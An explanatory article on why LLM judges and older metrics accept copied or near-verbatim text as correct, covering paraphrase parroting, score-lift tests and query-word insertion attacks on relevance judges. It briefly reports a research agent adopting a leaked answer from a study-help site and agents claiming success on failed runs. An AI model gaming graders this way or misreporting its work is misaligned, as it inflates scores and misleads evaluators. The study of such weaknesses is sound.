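# When model-based graders accept copied text as a correct answer

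## What does it mean for a judge to accept a copy?

In model-graded evaluation, one model marks the answers of the generative AI model being tested. The grading model is usually called a judge, and is usually a large language model too. It reads each answer, which might be an essay or the solution to a problem, and returns a score or a verdict such as "correct". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls automated grading "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI.

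Evaluators turned to judges because human marking is slow and expensive, and because a program that compares strings is unreliable when a right answer can take several forms. A judge can compare the meaning of answers that are worded differently. In the examples in OpenAI's developer documentation, a string check can fail the answer "1" when the key has "1.0", or a state's abbreviation when the key has the full name. OpenAI suggests a similarity measure or a model grader for such cases.

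A judge accepts a copy when it returns "correct" for an answer that merely reproduces an existing passage, called the source text, when the task called for something else. The copy may be exact or near-verbatim, with only small changes such as a few swapped words. The verdict is a false acceptance if a human who knew both the task and the source would have marked the answer wrong.

### From question to verdict

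In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a judge reaches its verdict from little information. According to UK AISI's documentation page *Model Grading*, the judge's prompt consists mainly of the question, the tested model's answer, a criterion and some instructions. One sample criterion is that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. Under the default instructions, the judge reasons first and then ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Code then extracts the last such grade, and the model's score is the average over all questions. By default, the judge receives only the original question and the final answer, so the prompt leaves out anything the tested model looked up in between unless the evaluator chooses to include it.

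The criterion may be one line or a full rubric, which NAAIMES defines as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, developed with experts in the subject. Many rubrics are much looser. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, had judges rate an answer from 1 to 10 on factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". None of these directly covers where an answer came from, though creativity comes closest. In another format, the judge picks the better of two answers. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

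In reference-based grading, the prompt also contains a reference answer, which the test's makers supply as correct. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions graded this way. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored" is graded "incorrect", and "I don't know" is graded "not attempted". When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand, they disagreed with the judge on two. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search on recent news, uses the same three verdicts in its grading prompt.

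In reference-free grading, the judge has the question, the answer and the rubric, but no reference answer to check against. Evaluators use it where no single right answer exists, as with stories, advice or research ideas. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing the two answers to each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference answer. The sample was tiny and the model dates from 2023, but sources such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommend supplying references for factual tasks. Judges do not always follow the reference, though. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced reference answers with wrong ones, and grading became much less reliable because the judges relied on what they had learned in training.

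Reference-based grading rewards resemblance to the answer key by design. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes an extreme example, a prompt to determine which output "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". This resemblance is harmless for a factual question, but problems start when the answer resembles some other text that the tested model was supposed to depart from.

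### A fable with the names changed

In this constructed example, a model receives Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow and must recall a different story with the same structure. In the fable, a fox praises the voice of a crow that has a piece of cheese in its beak. The crow opens its beak to sing, and the fox runs off with the cheese. A good answer might be the tale of a swindler who praises a locksmith's skill until the locksmith opens the safe to show off. The model instead returns a story about a magpie, a jackal and a piece of cheese, in almost the same sentences as the original.

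The judge's only criterion is whether the answer has the same structure as the fable. The judge returns "correct", but a human marker writes "incorrect" because the model didn't recall a story and only changed two names in the one it already had.

On its own terms the judge's verdict is true. The magpie stands where the crow stood, the jackal where the fox stood, and the cheese is still cheese. The copy probably matches the fable better than any honest answer could, since a story that really is different will fit a little loosely somewhere. (The locksmith does not drop anything.)

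*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) summarises a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner that separates two kinds of likeness. Two systems can share attributes, as two birds do, or they can share relations, as when a planet orbits the sun and an electron orbits a nucleus. An analogy has high relational similarity and low attribute similarity. If both are high, the likeness is merely literal, which roughly describes the magpie story. Because the rubric covered only relations, a grader using it could not distinguish an analogy from a repetition.

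Petersen and colleagues call the missing step retrieval, the fetching of a suitable analogue from memory. For a language model, memory means its training data and sometimes a knowledge base it can query. They describe retrieval as a large challenge because the best match may share almost no surface features with the prompt, and studies of human subjects show that surface similarity misleads people's recall. Producing the renamed fable doesn't require this difficult step.

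A judge can accept a copy only because the model writes its answer freely. Petersen and colleagues point out that choosing an analogy from a list involves no retrieval, and several well-known tests work that way. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), the model sees a source story and two others and picks the more analogous one. In *AnaloBench* (2024), the model looks for the match in a bank of either a handful of stories or about 200. Because the candidates are fixed in advance, the model cannot hand in a renamed source. Good results on these tests therefore don't show how the same model, or its judge, would do on the fable task.

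High agreement between model judges and humans on analogies also doesn't show that the judges would reject a renamed copy. For *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), a project that looks for ideas scientists could carry from one field to another, one of the researchers checked the model judges by hand. The researcher and the judges agreed on 92% of 50 items in one task, and on 92% and 96% of two sets of 25 in another. These are strong figures for current models, but the items paired separate scientific papers, so a judge could reach them without ever being tested on a renamed copy.

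"Retrieval" has a second meaning in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. An evaluator who suspects copying may run a retrieval check, which means searching a corpus or the web for the text an answer came from and comparing the two. In the fable example, the human's complaint is about the model's retrieval, which never took place. A retrieval check on the same answer would take seconds because the source text is in the prompt.

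### Where the copied text comes from

Copied text can come from the prompt, the training data or a live search during the test, and how easily the evaluator can find the source varies between the three.

When the prompt contains a source, the judge usually receives it too. The crudest form of copying is an answer that only repeats the question. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave such answers to a range of judges on a trivia test, and most of the judges correctly rejected them. Some of the same judges accepted the bare answers "Yes" and "Sure" more often, and some even rejected answers that matched a reference answer word for word. The result applies only partly to the fable, because each judge in that experiment had reference answers, and a repeated trivia question plainly lacks the fact they contain, whereas a renamed fable includes everything its rubric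 mentions.

Text from the training data reaches an answer through memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce particular passages because it was trained on them. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, give lawyers a more exact definition, which is that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it. They illustrate this with an exhibit from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, in which GPT-4 continued an article on the taxi trade almost word for word but dropped "signature" from "its signature yellow cabs". To allow for such small differences, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a passage as near-verbatim if a small number of edits, such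 as inserting, deleting or replacing a word, would turn it into the original. When an answer is copied from training data, the judge's prompt need not contain the source, and the evaluator may not know that one exists.

A model with web access can also find text while the test is running. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish finding the context of a question, such as the article it was based on, from finding the question together with its answer. In one of their examples, an AI research agent found the answer to a medical question on a study-help website, dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. The agent's log recorded the visit, but a judge that received only the question and the final answer would see an ordinary correct reply.

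Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data, or that the model can find them by searching. Memorisation means that a model can reproduce a text it was trained on. Either can happen without the other, since a model may have memorised a poem that no test uses, and a test may have leaked into training data without the model being able to recite any of it. In both cases, a good answer may reflect recall of a text the model has already seen rather than the ability being tested. This ambiguity is called the memorisation confound.

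### When a copy is the right answer

Many tasks call for copying, such as quoting a passage, extracting a date exactly as it appears in a contract, or reciting the first verse of a national anthem. Copying is wrong when the task is to supply a new example, paraphrase, offer an original idea or derive a result. A copied derivation may be valid, but it doesn't show whether the model could have produced it. The fable shows how much the verdict depends on the task, and the table gives the proper mark for three copied answers under four instructions.

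| Instruction | The fable, word for word | The fable with a magpie and a jackal | Another old tale with the same structure, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the fable | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Retell the fable with other animals | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Recall a different story with the same structure | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Invent a new story with the same structure | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

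Each answer is right under one instruction and wrong under the others, even though its text is the same. The third column may be the least obvious, because a model that recites a second tale verbatim from its training data has copied every word and still done what the recall task required.

The same copied text can be wrong in one part of a response and required in another. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt meant to improve how models solve mathematics problems by having them first recall similar ones. The model must recall three problems that are distinct from one another and from the initial problem, "e.g., involving different numbers and names", so repeating the initial problem here would be an error. A few lines later, the prompt requires the model to copy and paste that same problem.

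The magpie story would satisfy Yasunaga and colleagues' parenthesis about numbers and names. In their sample output, GPT-3.5 begins with a problem about drawing two red balls from a bag and ends with one about drawing two green marbles from a bag. Whether those count as distinct problems depends on what the prompt is for. They may do well enough as warm-up exercises, and Yasunaga and colleagues did find that the method improved accuracy, but they would be weak evidence that a model can recall varied examples.

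The same difficulty arises in research on memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) notes that in real text it is hard to separate desirable memorisation, such as facts and verbatim quotations, from undesirable memorisation, such as personal information. The study therefore planted artificial sequences in the training data, so that any reproduction of them would be unwanted. Someone grading ordinary answers can't do this and must look at the task to decide whether copying is acceptable.

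A false acceptance thus results from a mismatch between the task, the rubric and the verdict. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define in advance the "measurement construct", the specific ability that a test should measure. For the fable, the construct was recalling a story by its structure, but the rubric measured only structural likeness. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating in evaluations by this kind of gap between what a task should measure and how its makers implemented it. The definition depends on the damage to the measurement, so it can apply to a model that did not plan to deceive anyone.

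Such gaps matter because each wrongly passed answer raises the model's score. Suppose humans would pass 60 answers out of 100, and a judge passes the same 60 plus ten renamed fables. The model's reported score is then 70%, of which ten points are score inflation. The evaluator could make the rubric match the task by adding a line that requires a different story, but the judge can hardly apply that line when the source text is an obscure web page that nobody put in its prompt.

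## Did automatic scoring reward copying before language models became judges?

Automatic scoring rewarded copying in paraphrasing, translation and summarisation, sometimes by wide margins, and programs that score test-takers' writing showed signs of a related weakness. The experiments mostly date from 2001 to 2022 and concern formulas and small trained models, so their numbers don't apply to today's judges. They are still useful because the source text was visible in nearly every case, which makes it easy to see how a copy scored highest.

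### Repeating the input

Paraphrase generation is the task of restating a sentence in different words. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria for a good paraphrase: it keeps the meaning of the input and differs from it in wording or syntax. A system that returns the input unchanged meets the first criterion perfectly but fails the second.

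Researchers nevertheless scored paraphrases with metrics borrowed from tasks that have no second criterion. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002), measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a reference answer. ROUGE, designed for summaries, also counts shared word sequences but gives more weight to how much of the reference the output recovers. Embedding-similarity metrics such as BERTScore use a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then compare those numbers.

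In a constructed example, a system is asked to paraphrase "How can I learn to play chess quickly?" and the reference paraphrase is "What is the fastest way to learn to play chess?" If the system repeats the input, four of its eight words ("learn to play chess") match the reference. "Any tips for picking up chess fast?" is a real paraphrase, but only one of its seven words matches. BLEU and ROUGE both score the copy higher. Embedding similarity gives the real paraphrase more credit, but the copy still scores well because its meaning matches the reference, and it gets the maximum score if the metric compares the output with the input.

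Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, "parroted" every input sentence in three datasets, returning it unchanged as the output, and compared the scores with those of the best published systems. The Quora dataset pairs questions that mean the same thing, the Twitter dataset pairs tweets that link to the same web address, and MSCOCO pairs captions that different people wrote for one image. Besides BLEU, they used METEOR, another word-matching metric, and TER, which divides the number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference by the average reference length.

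| Dataset | Metric | Best published system | Input repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | BLEU | 43.54 | 41.59 |
| Quora | METEOR | 33.6 | 38.60 |
| Quora | TER (lower is better) | 39.5 | 45.22 |
| Twitter | BLEU | 45.74 | 65.26 |
| Twitter | METEOR | 20.18 | 41.73 |
| MSCOCO | BLEU | 44.0 | 19.0 |
| MSCOCO | METEOR | 34.7 | 23.9 |
| MSCOCO | TER (lower is better) | 37.1 | 70.4 |

Copying the input outscored the published systems on both Twitter metrics and on one of the three Quora metrics, even though it required no training and those systems had trained on at least 100,000 examples. The earlier papers hadn't specified their test sentences, so Mao and Lee scored copying on the full Quora and Twitter datasets, which weakens the comparison. To check whether this mattered, they also drew 1,200 random test sets from Quora and 250 from Twitter. Copying beat the published METEOR score in every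 Quora draw and fell below the published BLEU score in every one, so the pattern in the table is probably not due to sampling.

The MSCOCO rows show that a parrot's score measures how close the references already are to the inputs. Two captions of one photograph often mention different things, and human raters in earlier work rated their relevance to each other at only 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for the Quora pairs. Tweets about the same link are presumably much closer to each other, since people who share an article often share its headline too.

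Mao and Lee also tested copies with the start cut off. On Twitter, they could cut the first 42% of the input and still beat the best published BLEU score, and for METEOR they could cut 56%. A tweet missing that much text is not a paraphrase. On Quora, however, cutting just over 10% was enough to put the copies slightly below the published METEOR score.

They offered two explanations: the published models might also have been parroting, or BLEU and METEOR might be unsuitable for the task. The earlier papers printed only a few sample outputs, too few to decide between the two. Either way, a high score on these datasets was not evidence that a system could paraphrase.

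### A penalty for overlap

One remedy was to subtract credit for resemblance to the input. The metric iBLEU does this with a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, references) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, input)

*Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021) included a copy baseline, which returns every input unchanged. On Quora questions, the baseline had a BLEU score of 32.61, higher than any trained system's. But its overlap with the input was 100 by definition, so with α set to 0.7, its iBLEU was 0.7 × 32.61 − 0.3 × 100, or about −7.2, the lowest in the comparison.

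iBLEU's penalty for copying works only if it is weighted heavily enough. In *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) ran the same copying baseline on their own selection of Quora questions, and it came first on BLEU, three versions of ROUGE and iBLEU. It scored 30.4 on BLEU and 24.3 on iBLEU, so the penalty lowered its score by only about six points. A supervised model scored 22.3 on BLEU, and Niu and colleagues' best model scored 14.1. Human annotators who compared those two models preferred Niu and colleagues' model in 41% of judgements and the supervised model in 31%, the reverse of their BLEU ranking.

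Copying was a practical worry for this team, because the pretrained models they started from tended to reproduce the input when left alone. Their system therefore blocked it during generation: when the model produced a word from the input, it often could not produce the input's next word immediately afterwards. For scoring, they proposed BERT-iBLEU, which combines BERTScore with self-BLEU, the BLEU overlap between output and input. Both run from 0 to 1 here, and β is set to 4 to give meaning more weight than novelty:

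BERT-iBLEU = (β + 1) ÷ (β ÷ BERTScore + 1 ÷ (1 − self-BLEU))

This is a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that collapses when either part is close to zero. An exact copy has a perfect BERTScore of 1, but its self-BLEU is also 1, which leaves nothing for novelty and gives a total of 0. An ordinary weighted average would have given the same copy 0.8. For a near-verbatim copy with a BERTScore of 0.98 and a self-BLEU of 0.8, the formula gives about 0.55, while a freer paraphrase with 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.88. (These last two cases are invented to show the arithmetic.)

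Niu and colleagues compared the metrics with human judgments. Annotators saw an input with two paraphrases and chose the better one overall. When two annotators agreed, BERT-iBLEU matched their ranking 68.9% of the time, BLEU 45.3% and iBLEU 39.4%. The ROUGE versions ranged from 5.4% to 21.8%. iBLEU did worse than BLEU even though it penalizes copying and BLEU does not.

The 68.9% figure measures agreement on ordinary paraphrases, because the annotators compared model outputs and dataset references, none of which were deliberate copies. The team also used BERT-iBLEU to select outputs while building the system that then ranked first on that metric.

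On a second dataset, ParaNMT, the copy had a BLEU score of 18.4, against 30.9 for the strongest model, and finished below every model but one. ParaNMT consists of sentences that a program translated from Czech back into English, and the test set kept only references whose syntax differed from the input. Niu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since each model had ten attempts per sentence, of which only the best counted, and the copy had one. Still, the result fits the pattern in the MSCOCO rows that copying scores poorly when the references differ greatly from the inputs.

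Shen and colleagues later tested the metrics on English tweets and Chinese questions, with results less favourable to BERT-iBLEU. On the original English data, its correlation with human scores was 0.488 (1 would be perfect agreement), about the same as the 0.491 for a plain BERTScore comparison with the input. When they added unchanged inputs to the candidates, each with a human score of zero, the correlations fell to 0.327 for BERT-iBLEU and 0.316 for BERTScore. The drop for BERT-iBLEU is surprising because its formula scores an exact copy as zero. Shen and colleagues call the added copies a "toy" way of testing for divergence.

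In another experiment, Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by selecting pairs of candidates that were about equally close to the input in meaning, with at least one also close to it in wording. Human scores rose as the wording moved further from the input, while scores from all the standard metrics fell. Human scores stopped rising beyond a distance of about a third, on a scale where 0 is an exact copy. In one example, humans gave 0.4 to "NLP is a promising research field", which changes one word of its input, and 1.0 to both "NLP is a promising study area" and a complete rewrite.

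Their own metric, ParaScore, follows this pattern by adding a term to the similarity score. The term is −1 for an exact copy, rises with distance until the distance reaches 0.35, and then stays flat. With the copies added, ParaScore's correlation on the English data was 0.527, slightly higher than before.

### Articles as their own summaries

Copying also worked outside paraphrasing. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a "copy-source test", which submits the source text as the translation or summary. The metric COMET-QE scores a translation by comparing it with the original. On a set of Chinese talks, it gave the untranslated Chinese 0.073 and a human English translation 0.062, because it does not account for the output's language.

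The summarization test used the entire news article as the summary. UniEval, the metric in this history closest to a model judge with a rubric, is a trained model that rates coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It gave the article an overall score of 0.920, compared with 0.864 for the human-written summary. As with the renamed fable, each rating is defensible individually. An article is coherent, fluent, relevant to itself and perfectly consistent with itself, but UniEval had no rating for whether it was a summary.

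Some metrics did not reward copying under certain settings. The recall version of BERTScore, which measures how much of the reference the output covers, favoured the full article. On the version that also counts how much of the output is superfluous, the score dropped from 0.223 to 0.065.

### Essays and borrowed words

Some essay tests give test-takers source texts to write about, which allows a comparison with human graders. *Using multiple texts in an integrated writing assessment* (Plakans and Gebril, 2013) examined 480 responses to a task in the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Test-takers read one text, listened to another that took a different view, and wrote a comparative summary. Lower-scoring essays contained more verbatim wording from the sources. Measures of source use together explained over half the variation in scores, but verbatim copying was one of the weaker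 predictors. The correlation also doesn't show that raters penalized copying, since test-takers with weaker English may both copy more and write worse.

A program could easily treat the same borrowing as skill. Gebril and Plakans (2016), in *Source-based tasks in academic writing assessment*, measured the variety of vocabulary in such essays with and without the words from the reading. The borrowed words made a significant difference, and vocabulary variety played a substantial role in the scores. A scoring engine that counts varied vocabulary would therefore partly measure the vocabulary of the reading passage.

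Direct attempts to fool essay-scoring engines go back at least to 2001, when researchers invited experts to write essays that would trick e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's (ETS) engine. According to a summary by the US teachers' organisation NCTE, human readers agreed with one another within one point 92% of the time, and e-rater agreed with them 65% of the time, more often scoring too high than too low when it erred. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions flagged repetitive essays and sent them to human raters, so repetition was evidently one of the successful tricks.

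Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argued for testing scoring engines before launch and proposed a general framework, which they tried on open-source programs for marking short answers. An ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes such a test. The evaluator scores a batch of real responses, alters each one without adding content, and scores them again. The "score lift" is the second average minus the first. Unlike score inflation, it can be measured without human marks, because a change that adds no content should not raise the score.

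The patent reports how three scoring engines graded altered responses to ten test questions. The alterations were repeating the response once or twice, inserting up to 30 academic words, or inserting 15 or 30 random words from the question. Adding words from the question raised scores somewhat on all three engines, since an engine can wrongly count those words as evidence that a response is on topic. On the most vulnerable engine, scores rose by an average of 0.18 points when the response appeared three times, and the best combination of alterations raised the average score by more than a point on four of the ten questions.

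These tests inserted scattered words, never a whole copied passage, so they show only that engines gave credit for borrowed vocabulary. By contrast, ACARA's *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, a study for Australia's national school tests, found an engine called CRASE "resilient to attempts to manipulate marking". That is encouraging about manipulation in general, but it doesn't settle how engines treat text copied from a source.

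### Why a stricter pass mark does not help

When a metric measures similarity to the input, an evaluator can't exclude copies by raising the pass mark, because a copy gets the top score and good paraphrases would fail first. Either the metric needs a separate term for copying, as in BERT-iBLEU and ParaScore, or the evaluator needs a separate test. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* recommends comparing each submission with its source and rejecting matches. The testing company Pearson now runs a detector for memorised templates alongside its essay scorer, as Samant, Becker and colleagues describe in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025).

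## Why does a language-model judge accept copied text?

Four explanations seem plausible for why a language-model judge accepts copied text: it isn't given the source text, its rubric doesn't cover copying, it mistakes shared wording for a correct match, or it favours fluent and familiar text. Copies got high BLEU scores because BLEU counts shared n-grams, but that can't explain the judge's errors because it doesn't count them. The first two explanations are enough to account for many false acceptances, including that of the renamed fable. Shared wording does raise some judges' marks, although the clearest experiments were on search results and mostly used small or older models. Several studies have found that judges favour familiar text, but none tested memorised passages.

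### A source the judge never sees

A judge that receives only a question, a rubric and an answer can recognise a copied passage only if it memorised that passage in training. It may not have memorised an obscure web page or a recent paper. Text copied from such a source then looks like any other competent writing, and "correct" is a reasonable verdict given the prompt.

Human experts make the same mistake. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) discusses "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a research proposal that a language model wrote. An earlier study had showcased it, but that study's expert reviewers hadn't noticed that the proposal reworked an existing paper, probably because their job was to rate novelty and feasibility. Experts in the later study assumed there might be plagiarism and found the original paper, whose authors confirmed the match.

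This case supports two of the explanations but doesn't distinguish between them. The first reviewers didn't have the source and weren't told to look for one, while the second group found it because they were looking. It's therefore unclear whether the first group would have objected if they had been given the original paper.

A missing source can't be the whole explanation, because judges also accept copies when they are given the source. The fable was in the prompt, and UniEval had the news article when it rated that article as its own summary. Judges can also make little use of the evidence they have. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges had screenshots of what the agent did, but their verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. Adding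 the source text to a judge's prompt may therefore help less than expected.

### A rubric that doesn't mention copying

Many rubrics define correctness entirely by content. The judge in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) had to compare an answer with the reference and "judge based on content alignment". The judge in *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), a study of how chatbots remember long conversations, had to decide whether an answer conveyed the same core meaning as the reference, and was to accept synonyms and paraphrases. Under either prompt, a judge that passes a copied answer with the right content has followed its instructions.

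Two findings suggest that adding a line to the rubric that forbids copying wouldn't always stop a judge from accepting copied text, though none of the experiments in this section added one.

Adding a rule about copying to the grading prompt might make grading harder for weaker judges. Thakur and colleagues wrote four versions of their prompt, from a bare request of 45 tokens (words or parts of words) to 301 tokens of guidelines and examples. With more guidance, the strongest judges agreed with humans slightly more often, but the others agreed less, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

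The other concerns rubrics with several criteria. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so earlier scores can influence later ones. A judge that has just given the magpie story full marks for structure may then score its originality too high in the same reply, though this is an extrapolation, since originality wasn't one of the four criteria.

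### Query words in irrelevant passages

The most direct tests of whether shared wording affects a judge's ratings come from relevance labelling, in which the judge rates how well a passage answers a search query. Researchers use these labels to compare search engines.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 4,222 passages and 129 queries from two years of TREC, a series of search evaluations. NIST's human assessors label TREC passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The models were Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Command-R and Command-R+, Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each was tested with three prompts. The basic prompt gave the scale and asked for a number, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report.

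Human assessors labelled 33% of the passages relevant (a label of 2 or 3), while the five strongest models labelled between 31% and 84% relevant, depending on the model and the prompt. The models' "relevant" labels were correct only 39% to 69% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for their "irrelevant" labels. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected.

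That difference doesn't prove that the words caused the errors, because passages that share words with a query also tend to be closer to its topic. Alaofi and colleagues therefore built passages that deserved a 0 even if they contained the query's words. Some were made of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. The others were real passages that both NIST's assessors and the model under test had labelled irrelevant, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted the query into each passage, either whole at one random point or as separate words at random points.

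With the basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the nonsense passages "perfectly relevant", although the prompt reserves that label for a passage that "contains the exact answer". The whole query caused errors more often than the scattered words did, and the two longer prompts reduced the problem. GPT-4 made more errors on the real passages, but they were smaller, mostly labels of 1 ("related"). Those errors are more understandable because a search engine had returned each of these passages for its query.

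For the other eight models, Alaofi and colleagues report the average size of the error instead of the share of passages accepted. Most of the models were susceptible to some degree, but GPT-4o was highly resistant, especially to nonsense passages. In a further test, the passages opened with a false statement that they were dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. The larger models, except Command-R+, gave every nonsense passage with this opening a 0. Claiming relevance openly therefore worked less well than copying the question, perhaps because the claim is easy to recognise as a trick.

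Inserting the query into a passage adds both the query's words and its topic. To separate the two, in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first measured how often each model's label was higher or lower than the human label on unedited passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluations. The table gives the results for a choice between relevant and not relevant.

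| Judge | Too high, 2019 | Too low, 2019 | Too high, 2020 | Too low, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 22.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 2.8% |

All four models erred mainly by grading too high, and Gemma made this error about twice as often as the others. On the full scale from 0 to 3, between 45% and 67% of the labels were too high. The models' confidence was also no lower when they were wrong. In the simple task, each assigned a probability of more than 95% to its verdict even on passages it wrongly accepted, so an evaluator couldn't have found the false acceptances by looking for low-probability verdicts.

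Yu and colleagues then took passages that both the humans and the model had labelled irrelevant and added one of three kinds of sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the meaning-only sentence stated that "these orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size, which answers the question without using its words. The words-only sentence stated that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appeared together as an example of word grouping, which does not answer the question. The third kind was the query itself.

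With the meaning-only sentence, most models labelled the passage 1 or 2, and rarely 3, even though it now contained an answer. With the words-only sentence, Gemma's labels were about as high as for the real answer, while Qwen's mostly stayed at 0. The bare query affected Gemma most, leading it to label most of these irrelevant passages perfectly relevant. Mistral and Qwen were affected relatively little.

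Gemma thus rated a copy of the question higher than an answer to it. The other models' results show that not every language-model judge does this. Training or size may explain the difference, but four small models are too few to tell which.

Both experiments tested copies of the query, which differs from copying a source text in two ways. First, query words are normally a fair sign of relevance, so a judge that gives them too much weight is overusing a sensible rule. Second, the passages around the copied words were irrelevant or meaningless, whereas a copied fable or proof is coherent and has plenty of merit apart from the words it shares with the source. The experiments show that copied words can raise a judge's mark when nothing else about the text has improved, but they don't measure how often a judge would accept a copied source.

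### Tests in which shared wording didn't help

Judges seem much harder to mislead with words alone when they have a reference answer. That may be why most judges in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test rejected answers that just repeated the question.

Khatore and colleagues tried three simple tricks on judges that had reference answers. The tricks were to pad the answer, to be vague and offer several possible answers when unsure, and to put the correct answer near the start and contradict it later. Two models answered 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond, two difficult exam-style tests, first normally and then with each trick. Four judges, the largest of which was probably GPT-4.1 mini, compared the answers with the references.

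The tricks generally lowered scores. When the judges had to mark answers right or wrong, offering several answers turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of the GPQA questions. When they could give partial credit, the same trick raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, counting any increase, however small. Gemma 2 2B was the exception among the judges. It graded GPQA so leniently that it sometimes passed every answer in a group.

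The contradictory answers are the most informative here. Each contained the correct answer near the start, so a judge that only looked for matching words should have passed it. But a clean copy has no contradiction to give a judge a reason to reject it. Khatore and colleagues didn't test copied passages, so their results count more against the idea that judges only match words than against the idea that they accept copies.

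An's study compared two versions of a memory system. One stored conversations word for word in short chunks, and the other stored notes that a language model had extracted from them. Another model answered questions from whatever the system retrieved. On LoCoMo, a test with long multi-session conversations, the word-for-word version got 43.9% of 699 questions right and the notes version got 28.0%. This gap raised the concern that the judge might have been rewarding shared wording, since answers based on the original text might share more words with the reference answers.

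An therefore had seven judges from five companies mark the stored answers again. The gap persisted with every judge, ranging from 13.0 to 17.0 points on LoCoMo and from 19.4 to 23.8 on a second test. This rules out a quirk of one judge, but not a weakness shared by all seven. Judges' errors tend to overlap. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made up of a single model had error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, although judges from different companies may be more independent.

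The human checks are more persuasive for that reason. In a sample of 100 answers, the original judge and a human annotator disagreed on five, and the judge was more lenient in three of them. An independent annotator disagreed with the judge on 11 and accepted the answer in ten of those. This annotator's leniency mostly benefited the word-for-word version, so the judge wasn't giving that version undue credit. All this applies to short factual answers graded against a reference, where the original wording is often exactly what the question calls for.

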